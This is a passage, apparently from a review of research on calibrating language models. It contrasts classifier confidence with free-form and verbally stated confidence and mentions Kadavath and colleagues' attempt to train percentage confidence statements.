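The classifier studies also did not deal with free-form answers. A sentiment classifier gives a probability for each of two labels, and its confidence is the higher one. Estimating a probability for a model that writes sentences requires deciding which answers count as the same and drawing many samples per question. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* both measure ECE over the answer options, so they stay close to the classifier's setting. The evidence that base models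 are calibrated over the meanings of their answers, rather than over option letters, comes mainly from the 2025 sampling experiments.

Confidence stated in words is even further from the older work. When a chat model writes "I'm 80% sure", the number is part of its text and can disagree with the probabilities of its tokens. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state its confidence as a percentage in steps of ten. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would help it on new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they used an added output layer instead.
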